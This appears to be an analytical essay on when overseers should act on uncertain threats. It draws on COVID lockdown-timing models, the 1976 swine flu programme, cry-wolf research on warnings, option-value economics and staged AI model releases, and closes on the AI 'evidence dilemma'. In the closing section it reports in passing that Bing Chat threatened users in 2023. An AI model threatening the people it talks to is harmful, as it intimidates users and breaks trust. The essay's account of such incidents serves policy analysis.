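Most estimates of the harm caused by delay during COVID-19 come from counterfactual models. Researchers fit a model to what happened, move the intervention to another date, and run the model again.

Within weeks of the Chinese restrictions of 23 January 2020, Liu, Magal and colleagues (2020) modelled how the timing of restrictions affected case numbers in *Predicting the cumulative number of cases for the COVID-19 epidemic in China*. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) modelled the effect of timing in the United States, using county-level case counts and mobility data. Arnold and colleagues report their results: acting a week earlier would have averted 57% of reported infections and 54% of reported deaths by 3 May, and acting two weeks earlier would have averted 89% of both. In Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19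 Spread in the United States*, reviewers of the preprint objected that it lumped all the restrictions together, which limits what a government can learn from it. They also thought the results applied mainly to densely populated areas.

| Study | Outcome | Actual timing | One week earlier | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Reported cases, China | 65,000 | 4,500 | 820,000 |
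| Arnold and colleagues | Confirmed cases, England | 158,000 | 41,000 | not estimated |
| Knock and colleagues | First-wave deaths, England | 48,600 | 25,600 | 132,800 |

The first two rows follow almost directly from the growth rates. Liu and colleagues estimated early growth in China at 0.38 per day, which multiplies cases by 14 in a week, and 65,000 divided by 14 is about 4,600. The English cases in the second row fall by a factor of 3.8, which is also one week's growth. These models show how much difference a week can make, but they assume that the intervention would have worked just as well on the earlier date, so their agreement is not evidence that it would have.

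### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

The estimate by Knock and colleagues became publicly controversial. In November 2025, the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on political decisions during the pandemic. According to its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier, which would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July. The Inquiry also found that if the advisory restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

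The Inquiry said in its report's executive summary that modelling had "established" the figure. Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, criticised this wording as too certain in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, but did not question the Inquiry's conclusions. Knock and colleagues give a 95% interval of 15,900 to 38,400 deaths under an earlier lockdown, so even if the model is right, the number of lives saved could be anything from about 10,000 to 33,000.

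Humpherson had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the simulation moved the voluntary measures a week earlier along with the lockdown. The 23,000 figure therefore includes the benefit of a week of voluntary measures from about 9 March, which a lockdown on 16 March would not have provided by itself. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded the first point but held that the second did not change the position, because the finding rested on all the evidence and not on one model. That is a fair defence of the claim that the lockdown came too late, but it does not make 23,000 a sound estimate of the effect of the lockdown's date alone.

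Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, had already made a deeper criticism. They rebuilt the model and found that it allowed the trend in transmission to change only on 12 chosen dates, mostly those of government announcements or policy changes. When they instead fitted a smooth curve for transmission to the data and corrected two of the assumed delays between infection and hospital, they found that R was probably below 1 some days before the lockdown began. If so, the lockdown did not cause R's first fall below 1. They concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate how many people would have died if the lockdown had begun on a different date.

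Other evidence also suggests that infections peaked before the lockdown. A survey that tested a random sample of people for antibodies and asked when their symptoms had started implies that new infections peaked about nine days before the lockdown. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, worked backwards from deaths and also found that infections were falling before the lockdown. But Knock and colleagues found that only national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1, and they cite other British studies that agree.

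Wood and Wit do not claim that the lockdown had no effect, and their result does not support acting later. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that infections in mid-March were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days, which multiplies them by between 3.2 and 3.7 in a week. Even if voluntary measures and public alarm ended that growth, bringing them about a week sooner would have prevented many deaths. The dispute is mainly about which measures ended the growth, and the model cannot settle it because its transmission curve combines the effects of restrictions, weather and spontaneous caution. A model fitted to late March also cannot show whether people would have stayed at home as readily a week earlier, when far fewer had died.

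Counting deaths only to 1 July leaves out the autumn. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn restrictions had also come earlier. Some of the 23,000 deaths might then have been postponed instead of prevented. But delaying infections would still have saved lives, because treatment was improving and hospitals were coming under less strain. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of infected people who died fell from 1% at the start of the first wave to 0.79% by the end.

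## What false alarms cost

An overseer who acts sooner to avoid the harm from late action will raise more false alarms. Responding to a false alarm uses up resources such as vaccine, staff time and money. People also lose benefits, such as the lessons children would have had in a closed school, or the work people would have done with an AI system that its developer held back. The measure itself may have harmful side effects. And people who obeyed a warning that came to nothing may take the next one less seriously.

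Lifting the measure stops the direct cost and the forgone benefits from growing, but the money already spent is gone and some children may never catch up. Side effects can last for life, and the damage from lost trust comes only after the measure has ended. An overseer who plans to act early and reverse quickly if wrong therefore limits only some of these losses. All four losses belong in c_FP, the false-alarm term of the threshold formula, and leaving any of them out makes the action threshold too low.

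Losses that each person barely notices can add up. Until October 2007, the US National Weather Service issued tornado warnings for whole counties, which covered many people a safe distance from the storm. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that warning only the area around the storm would spare Americans over 160 million person-hours a year under warnings. Because many people ignore warnings, the reduction in time spent sheltering is smaller, about 66 million hours, worth $750 million. Delaying AI over a false alarm could forgo far larger benefits, among which the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the lives of people who would die before the delayed technology could save them.

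### Swine flu in 1976

In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), David Sencer, then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), and Donald Millar, who ran much of the programme there, describe what officials knew that spring. In February, laboratories found that army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, had been infected with a virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests showed that it had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. People under 50 had no antibodies to it. But investigators found no cases in the surrounding communities.

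The government had to decide quickly whether to order vaccine. Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the next winter's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters, after which they could not have resumed production for several months. On 13 March, Sencer recommended that the government buy enough vaccine for everyone and pay the states to administer it. He argued in his memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". He was judging which error would be worse, but the only harm from a false alarm that he mentioned was the wasted money. President Gerald Ford accepted the plan, and Congress provided about $137 million.

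Vaccination began on 1 October, after a long delay in which manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government took on their liability for side effects. In November, a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis from which most patients recover but some die. More reports followed, and officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Since vaccination began, only one person, in Concordia, Missouri, had been found with swine flu that investigators could not trace directly to pigs.

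*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) describes a nationwide search that found 1,098 people who had developed the syndrome between October and January, 532 of whom had recently had the vaccine. The excess risk was just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 extra cases among 40 million people. The syndrome can cause paralysis, and about a fifth of patients still cannot walk after six months, according to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*.

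Mass vaccination that autumn was a false alarm, because the virus was not circulating. The March order to make vaccine is harder to classify. A new strain that passes between people who have no immunity to it would warrant making vaccine, and such a strain existed.

Joseph Califano, the health secretary who took office in 1977, asked two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, to draw lessons from the programme. In the *Foreword* to their 1978 report, they list "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided" among the programme's main features. As the closing chapter, *Reflections*, explains, the decision to manufacture vaccine had a two-week deadline and the decision to begin mass vaccination did not, but Sencer presented them as one. Neustadt and Fineberg would have ordered the vaccine but started vaccination only after a trigger that everyone could understand,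 such as a second outbreak of a given size. In March 1976, at least one of the government's vaccine advisers had similarly proposed making the vaccine and stockpiling it.

The side effects alone don't show that the decision to vaccinate was wrong. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death from the vaccine at about one in two million. Suppose a pandemic would have killed one unvaccinated person in 5,000, and the vaccine would have halved that risk. Vaccination would then have prevented one death for every 10,000 people vaccinated if the pandemic came. Counting only deaths, vaccinating everyone would have been better than vaccinating nobody if the probability of a pandemic was above about 0.5%. But the real alternative was to stockpile the vaccine and watch, which would have avoided the side effects but meant a slower start if the pandemic came.

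Sencer and Millar defend the decision by saying officials feared that if they waited for the virus to appear elsewhere, it would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccination. Some sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. Whether two months was fast enough depends on the doubling time. An outbreak of 500 people that doubles weekly reaches 128,000 in eight weeks, still a small share of the country, but one that doubles every three days would by then have infected most of the people it ever would. Two months also looks optimistic. *Starting and Stopping*, another chapter of the 1978 report, reports 6.4 million vaccinations in the second week of November. At that rate, the 146 million doses on order would have taken 23 weeks to administer, though a visible epidemic would presumably have brought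 people to the clinics faster.

Neustadt and Fineberg's other complaint, that nobody had written down what evidence would change the plan, is harder to answer. When Ford reconsidered the plan in the summer, he had nothing to measure events against. His advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible but would not estimate its probability, and the same had been true in March. If the plan had listed several quiet months as a reason to store the vaccine, those months would have counted as evidence.

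Officials also gave little thought to the most likely outcome, in which no pandemic arrived and the public blamed the vaccine for whatever happened after it. On 11 October, three elderly people with heart conditions died soon after their injections at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. Millar then explained, as he could have done in September, that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some deaths shortly after vaccination were inevitable.

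A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists trusted, and had now "lost its innocence". They had no measurement of the damage, but predicted that people would accuse the agency of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new. The memory did last, and *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines* traces European researchers' close watch for the syndrome in 2009 back to the American programme of 1976.

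### The 2009 declaration

In 2009 a new influenza virus did spread around the world, and the dispute was over its severity. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June, using criteria based on how widely the virus was spreading, not on how severe the illness was. Most patients recovered easily. The declaration triggered vaccine contracts that several European governments had signed, and some ended up with millions of doses they could not use. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason. The *BMJ* reported that some of WHO's advisers had financial ties to drug companies. In 2011 a review committee chaired by the same Harvey Fineberg found no sign that commercial interests had influenced the declaration, but it criticised WHO for not giving a clear measure of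 severity.

The declaration was accurate about the condition it described, so it wasn't a false alarm. The stronger complaint is that the contracts tied the purchase of vaccine for whole populations to a trigger that didn't measure severity. This repeated the bundling of 1976, except that it was agreed years ahead. Even the severity is less clear than the critics thought. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but Dawood and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year. Vaccination again had lasting side effects. Researchers later linked Pandemrix, a vaccine used in Europe, to narcolepsy in a small number of children.

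### Whether false alarms dull the next response

Tornado warnings offer the best chance to measure lost trust, because about three-quarters of American warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows, and the proportion varies from place to place. The results conflict. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where a higher proportion of warnings are false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in that proportion went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But casualties are only indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings.

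For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed residents of warned counties within a month of the event. They estimated that where the false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, residents had about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Yet residents had little idea how many false alarms they had lived through. Nearly two-thirds rated them as very rare, and residents' impressions did not predict what they did. If false alarms work by teaching people to distrust warnings, we would expect people's impressions to matter more than the official record. Some other difference between counties may explain part of the result, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

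Four later surveys found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, matched the answers of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States to five years of warning records for their counties. The actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action. The estimates lean slightly toward more protective action where the ratio was higher, and they are precise enough that an effect as strong as the one Trainor and colleagues measured looks unlikely in that region. But the respondents were recalling past tornadoes in an online survey, and about 30% of them lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen next time, 44% said they would be more critical, and many reported relief.

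Experiments avoid the problem that counties differ. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), participants trusted the advice less and followed it less often when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false than when 29 of 45 were. The effect was moderate, and reducing false alarms below the normal level did not significantly improve compliance.

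Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, randomly assigned people in the UK to receive accurate forecasts, forecasts prone to false alarms or forecasts prone to missed alarms. Over nine imaginary seasons, participants chose how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. False alarms occurred in about 47% of seasons in the false-alarm group and 14% in the accurate-forecast group. In a tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast. People who had seen many false alarms offered less for protection after a warning, but they still offered more when the forecast gave a higher chance of extreme weather, and that probability affected their offers much more than past false alarms did.

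So there is probably a modest cry-wolf effect, at least for familiar hazards and warnings that send people to the basement for an hour. Nobody has tested whether it stays modest when the false alarm is a two-month lockdown. Even a modest effect can move the threshold. In the earlier example, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a miss does 20 and η is about 5%. If a false alarm makes 5% of people ignore the next true warning, and they then suffer their full share of the 20 units, the false alarm does 2 units of harm in total and η rises to 9%.

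Repeated warnings can cause fatigue even when the danger is real. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts*, tracked 580,000 phones during the Chilean wildfires of February 2024. The first alerts prompted immediate evacuation, but later ones had less and less effect. Failing to warn also damages trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that the failures to warn before the eruptions of Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 brought lasting criticism, so an authority cannot protect its reputation just by staying quiet. The British experiment suggests that it may do better to state a probability, because a warning of a 30% chance is not obviously wrong if nothing happens.

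### When prevention looks like a false alarm

People often use the term "prevention paradox" for mistaking a successful intervention for a false alarm. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined it to describe how a measure that does a lot for a population may do little for each person in it.

When an overseer takes a strong measure and no disaster follows, the outcome is weak evidence about whether the threat was real. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of a real threat at 50%, and the measure would prevent 90% of such disasters. If no disaster happens, that chance falls only to 47%. If the measure would have prevented only 10% of them, the chance falls to 9%. The most useful evidence therefore comes from places where the overseer did little, or from the time before the measure could have worked.

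The 1976 vaccination programme cannot explain why swine flu failed to spread. According to *Starting and Stopping*, some small states vaccinated 80% of their adults and other places no more than 10%, but swine flu was absent from both. It had also failed to spread for nearly eight months before anyone was vaccinated. A lockdown ordered everywhere on the same day allows no such comparison, so the evidence has to come from what the measure intercepted, such as infections that tracers caught or flaws that engineers repaired before anyone exploited them.

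### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fluent paragraphs. It said it would withhold the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a much smaller version first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

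OpenAI knew in February that GPT-2's text was more convincing than any earlier model's. It did not know how many people wanted to misuse such a model, or whether the model would help them much. The restriction did little harm. Researchers waited almost nine months for a model with few commercial uses, and critics accused the company of seeking publicity. The restriction also did not keep the technology out of reach for long, since two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy in August using about $50,000 of computing.

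This was probably a false alarm. OpenAI eventually lifted the restriction completely, and the harm it had feared from this model did not occur on any scale that anyone noticed. The restriction can explain little of that, because almost nothing prevented misuse after November, though the delay did give researchers time to build tools for detecting the model's text. The decision was still defensible. Unlike the health officials of 1976, OpenAI moved in small steps, releasing a little, looking for misuse and then releasing more. Because the downsides of waiting were so small, even a small chance of serious misuse could justify it.

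### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts the announcement on 7 April 2026 that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The model was part of a fast trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months.

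The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe, but this shows little about what releasing Mythos Preview, a stronger model, would have done. Sceptics were right to look at a case where the restriction did not apply, and they pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests. But according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence published on 11 June, some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models were already near the maximum score. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, the version that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

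That index mostly measures how well a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations exceeded their 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several other AI tools on it.

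General users waited about nine weeks, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In the meantime, the public missed any benefits the model could have brought, and smaller organisations outside the programme couldn't use it to help repair their software. The June release doesn't show that the April restriction was unnecessary, because Anthropic replaced the restriction with a narrower measure rather than simply lifting it. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on the title question. Epoch AI concluded that wide availability would probably have forced everyone to repair software much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

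On that evidence, the restriction was probably not a false alarm, because the model could already exploit flaws when Anthropic acted. But withholding a model protects people only until someone else releases an equally capable one without safeguards. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reported in late June that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies no longer thought such abilities could be kept from malicious users. How much good the nine-week restriction did depends on how many of the flaws found in that time attackers would otherwise have used, and nobody has published that count.

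## When waiting for information is worth its price

Waiting can help an overseer avoid some false alarms, because the threat may disappear by itself or turn out to need a smaller response. The most detailed case for delay concerns diseases of crops and livestock. *Control fast or control smart* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2018) asks when an authority should act against a new outbreak if it learns more about the disease every day.

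They simulated a disease spreading among 1,000 farms from a single infected one. Each infected farm infects 1.5 others on average and stays infectious for about ten days, so infections double about every two weeks. The authority can vaccinate the animals on as many healthy farms as it likes, but only once. It wants to minimise

farms lost + 0.8 × farms vaccinated

so vaccinating a farm costs 80% as much as losing it. The authority sees every infection, but it does not know R₀ and has to estimate it from the spread so far.

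Thompson and colleagues ran 100,000 simulated outbreaks and tested each day as the time to vaccinate, always choosing the number of farms that looked best given the data available by then. The average cost was lowest when the authority waited until day 40, nearly three doublings after the start.

Part of the benefit of waiting came from learning. Outbreaks that lasted at least 50 days without intervention were not going to die out early, so waiting helped only by giving the authority a better estimate of R₀ and therefore of how many farms to vaccinate. For these outbreaks, the best day to intervene was day 28. The rest of the benefit came from the chance that the outbreak would end by itself. When the authority knew R₀ from the start, the best day was day 30.

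By a rough calculation, doing nothing is better on average than vaccinating when only one farm is infected, because the outbreak may die out on its own. The formula q = 1/R gives it a two-thirds chance of dying out, and if it takes off, it infects about 580 farms. Doing nothing therefore leads to about 190 infected farms on average. Bringing R below 1 requires vaccinating more than a third of all farms, which costs at least as much as 267 infected farms. With five infected farms, the chance of a large outbreak is 87%, doing nothing leads to about 500 infected farms on average, and vaccination is clearly worthwhile.

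This model favors delay because it assumes that vaccination is expensive, the disease spreads slowly and the authority detects every infection. The best day to vaccinate would come earlier if the vaccine were cheaper, the disease spread faster or the authority learned more slowly. Thompson and colleagues expect that if uncertainty shrank only slowly, their method would most likely favor acting at once. They also acknowledge that delaying treatment raises ethical problems, particularly when the patients are people.

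### Deciding week by week

Day 40 is the best date on average, but an authority facing one outbreak can do better by responding to what it sees. Thompson and colleagues designed a procedure for this, the Control Smart Algorithm, which the authority runs every week:

1. Use the infections seen so far to estimate how probable each value of R₀ is.
2. Pick a possible date for vaccination, either today or later. Draw a value of R₀ from the estimate and simulate the outbreak up to that date.
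3. Choose how many farms to vaccinate in the simulation, using everything the authority would know by then, including the new simulated infections.
4. Run the simulation to its end and record the cost. Repeat this many times to get the expected cost of vaccinating on that date.
5. Compare all the dates. If today has the lowest expected cost, vaccinate. Otherwise wait a week and start again with the new data.

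Because the simulated authority keeps learning, the expected cost of vaccinating later already accounts for the benefit of knowing more by then. In one example outbreak, the algorithm recommended waiting for four weeks and vaccinating on day 29.

Thompson and colleagues compared the algorithm with three simple triggers in outbreaks where R₀ ranged from 0 to 5. They optimized each trigger in advance. The best versions were to vaccinate after 15 days, once eight farms had been infected in total, or once seven were infected at the same time. The algorithm had a lower average cost than any of them and led to fewer large outbreaks. The best fixed date was much earlier than day 40, probably because most of these outbreaks grew faster. With an R₀ of 2.5, infections double in under five days.

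The algorithm did better than the fixed triggers partly by design, because no rule can have a lower expected cost if the authority's beliefs about R₀ are right. It also did better in a smaller population of 100 farms when those beliefs were systematically too high or too low, which is more informative. But when an expensive outbreak did occur, the costs were "top heavy" compared with those under the fixed triggers. An overseer who mainly fears the worst case should therefore not minimise the average cost. Thompson and colleagues suggest several other goals that the same procedure could serve.

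### What cannot be undone

Option value is what an overseer gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory for investments such as factories. A firm that builds today gives up the chance to learn more first, and it cannot get its money back if building turns out to be a mistake. So it should build only if the expected profit exceeds the cost by some margin.

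Dangerfield, Whalley and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of variation in management objectives on responses to invading diseases*, apply the theory to forests. A manager who buys spraying equipment cannot recover the full price, and the disease may spread less than expected. Waiting can therefore be best even when the expected damage is greater than the cost of control. According to the earlier work they review, the more unpredictable the spread, the larger the infected area should be before the manager acts. The manager should act sooner if they can cancel the control later and recover some of its cost.

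Damage can be irreversible too, and this favours early restraint. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. An owner who leaves the land alone this year can still develop it next year, but cannot undo development. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates the result that it is best to hold off, even at some loss, when the choice is all or nothing and the owner may learn more about the future benefits.

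The advice to wait for more information can therefore mean opposite things. A regulator considering an expensive restriction on AI would leave developers alone for now, while a developer considering whether to publish a model's weights would keep them private.

A decision often involves both kinds of loss. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which a government can make a one-time payment of $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. In ten years, the annual harm per ton will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The pollutant decays by 2% a year, and the government discounts future costs at 4% a year.

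An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors acting now, because ending the emissions costs $2 billion and prevents $2.5 billion of harm. But waiting ten years would let the government keep its money if the harm proves to be low. Pindyck compares the expected saving from waiting with the expected harm from the extra pollution, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Saved by waiting | Extra harm from waiting | Better choice |
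|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.33 billion | $1.24 billion | Wait |
| Pollutant decays half as fast | $1.33 billion | $1.49 billion | Act now |
| Government can recover 90% of the cost | $0.73 billion | $0.82 billion | Act now |
| Harm will be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30 | $1.33 billion | $0.82 billion | Wait |

Longer-lasting damage and a reversible policy both favour acting now. Greater uncertainty about the harm favours waiting, even if the average harm stays the same. If the harm proves high, the government will end the emissions whether or not it waits. Waiting helps when the harm proves low, and the lower it is, the more the government would have regretted spending the money.

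That last result does not apply to a threat whose growth rate is uncertain, because the pollution Pindyck studies accumulates steadily instead of multiplying. Suppose an overseer will wait three months. If the threat doubles every month, it grows eightfold. If it is instead equally likely not to grow at all or to double twice a month, the average growth rate is the same, but the expected size after three months is 32.5 times the original. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore makes a wait of fixed length more dangerous, even though it also gives the overseer more to learn.

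The economist Charles Sims observes that in environmental problems the cost of reversing a policy often matters more than irreversible damage, so on balance governments should act later. He includes both political inflexibility and money already spent in that cost. He then asks whether the conclusion still holds when damage becomes irreversible at a tipping point. That case more closely resembles an outbreak that grows too large for contact tracing, or an AI model whose weights are public.

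### Why the prospect of learning can favour less caution

It seems natural that someone who expects better information next year should be more careful today. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved a theorem that shows when this is true. A person chooses an amount x, receives some information, and then makes a further choice. Let J(x, ξ) be the best expected result still available after choosing x, if the person then holds the beliefs ξ. The theorem concerns the slope of J with respect to x, which measures how much a slightly larger x would help later:

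- if the slope is a convex function of the beliefs (one that curves upwards), the prospect of better information makes the best x larger or leaves it unchanged;
- if the slope is concave (curving downwards), that prospect makes the best x smaller or leaves it unchanged;
- if it is neither, the effect can go either way.

This is because better information will push the person's beliefs further from where they are now, in one direction or another, without changing their average. Spreading out a function's inputs in this way raises its average value if the function is convex and lowers it if the function is concave.

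Epstein confirms the intuitive view that, in an all-or-nothing choice, the prospect of learning more discourages an irreversible step. The same prospect leads a planner to pave over less farmland when roads can never become farms again. But it can either raise or lower saving. Someone who will soon know more about investment returns has a reason to save more, in order to use that knowledge, and a reason to save less, because better decisions later will make the savings go further. Which reason is stronger depends on the person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how much they dislike proportional swings in consumption. They save more if it is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

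Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose use today may later prove harmful. They found that expected scientific progress justifies using less of it now only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty makes people save. For the preferences in Epstein's saving example, this again requires a relative risk aversion below 1. People who are more risk-averse than that should use more of the product now, because they can adjust once they learn how harmful it is.

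Narain and colleagues think such exceptions are rare and probably unimportant in practice. They show that several conditions earlier economists treated as necessary for caution are only sufficient, so caution can be right even when they fail. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* still finds an exception when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

For AI, expecting better tests next year is therefore a good reason to delay a single irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. It is a weaker reason for caution in choices of degree, such as how fast to increase a system's abilities, because an overseer who expects to know more soon may reasonably accept more risk in the meantime.

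### How many doublings the truth is worth

A simple example shows that waiting is worthwhile only up to a limit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. Acting means a loss of 10 units but removes the danger. Waiting reveals for certain whether the danger is real, but if it is, the delay does D units of extra damage and the overseer still has to act.

Acting now costs 10. Waiting costs nothing if there is no danger and 10 + D if there is, so it has the lower expected cost while

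0.2 × (10 + D) < 10

which is true while D is below 40. Now suppose that the damage grows with the danger, so that D = 5 × 2^k if the danger doubles k times before the answer arrives.

| Doublings before the answer | Extra damage if the danger is real | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 80 | 18 |

The advantage of waiting is gone after three doublings, which take nine days if the danger doubles every three days and two years if it doubles every eight months.

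Real studies are seldom conclusive, which shortens the acceptable wait. Suppose the study detects 80% of real dangers but also raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, and a danger that nobody acts on does 100 units of damage. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.16 × (10 + D) for the dangers it detects, 4 for those it misses and 0.8 for the false alarms. Waiting is better than acting immediately only while D is below 22.5, which allows just over two doublings.

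The longest worthwhile wait is also shorter when the action can be partly reversed. If the overseer can recover half of the 10 units after learning there was no danger, acting now loses only 6 units on average. Even a perfect study is then worth waiting for only if it takes no more than two doublings.

The example also shows the value of getting the answer sooner. If a perfect study takes four doublings, the overseer should act now, at a loss of 10. If the overseer can shorten the study to two doublings, waiting is better, with an expected loss of 6. Speeding up the study is therefore worth up to 4 units.

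### The evidence dilemma

Governments face this problem with AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that reaches American regulators, also lists the gap between abilities and evidence among the main difficulties of regulating AI. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

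Many politicians and researchers want evidence before governments regulate AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several statements of this view to dispute it. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of other computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that governments should not act on estimates of catastrophic risk, because there is no past data to calibrate them against. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani wrote that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

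Option value theory supports much of this. A law can be hard to repeal, so a mistaken one can do lasting harm. Early rules can also be poorly targeted. Bengio and colleagues point out that some governments use the amount of computing that went into training an AI model to decide whether it needs extra precautions, but developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing when it answers questions. They also report that there is little evidence on how well current methods of managing AI risk work in practice. A government that waited might choose a better rule, as the authority in the farm model chose a better number of farms.

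Casper and colleagues reply that a government won't necessarily get more evidence by waiting. Developers control much of the evidence and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure. Demands for more proof have also been misused before. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and industries later used similar arguments about acid rain and climate change. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to AI companies that their article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

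Their own proposal depends on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models, limit what developers may do with AI. Process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because these produce the missing evidence and the worst likely result is some unnecessary paperwork.

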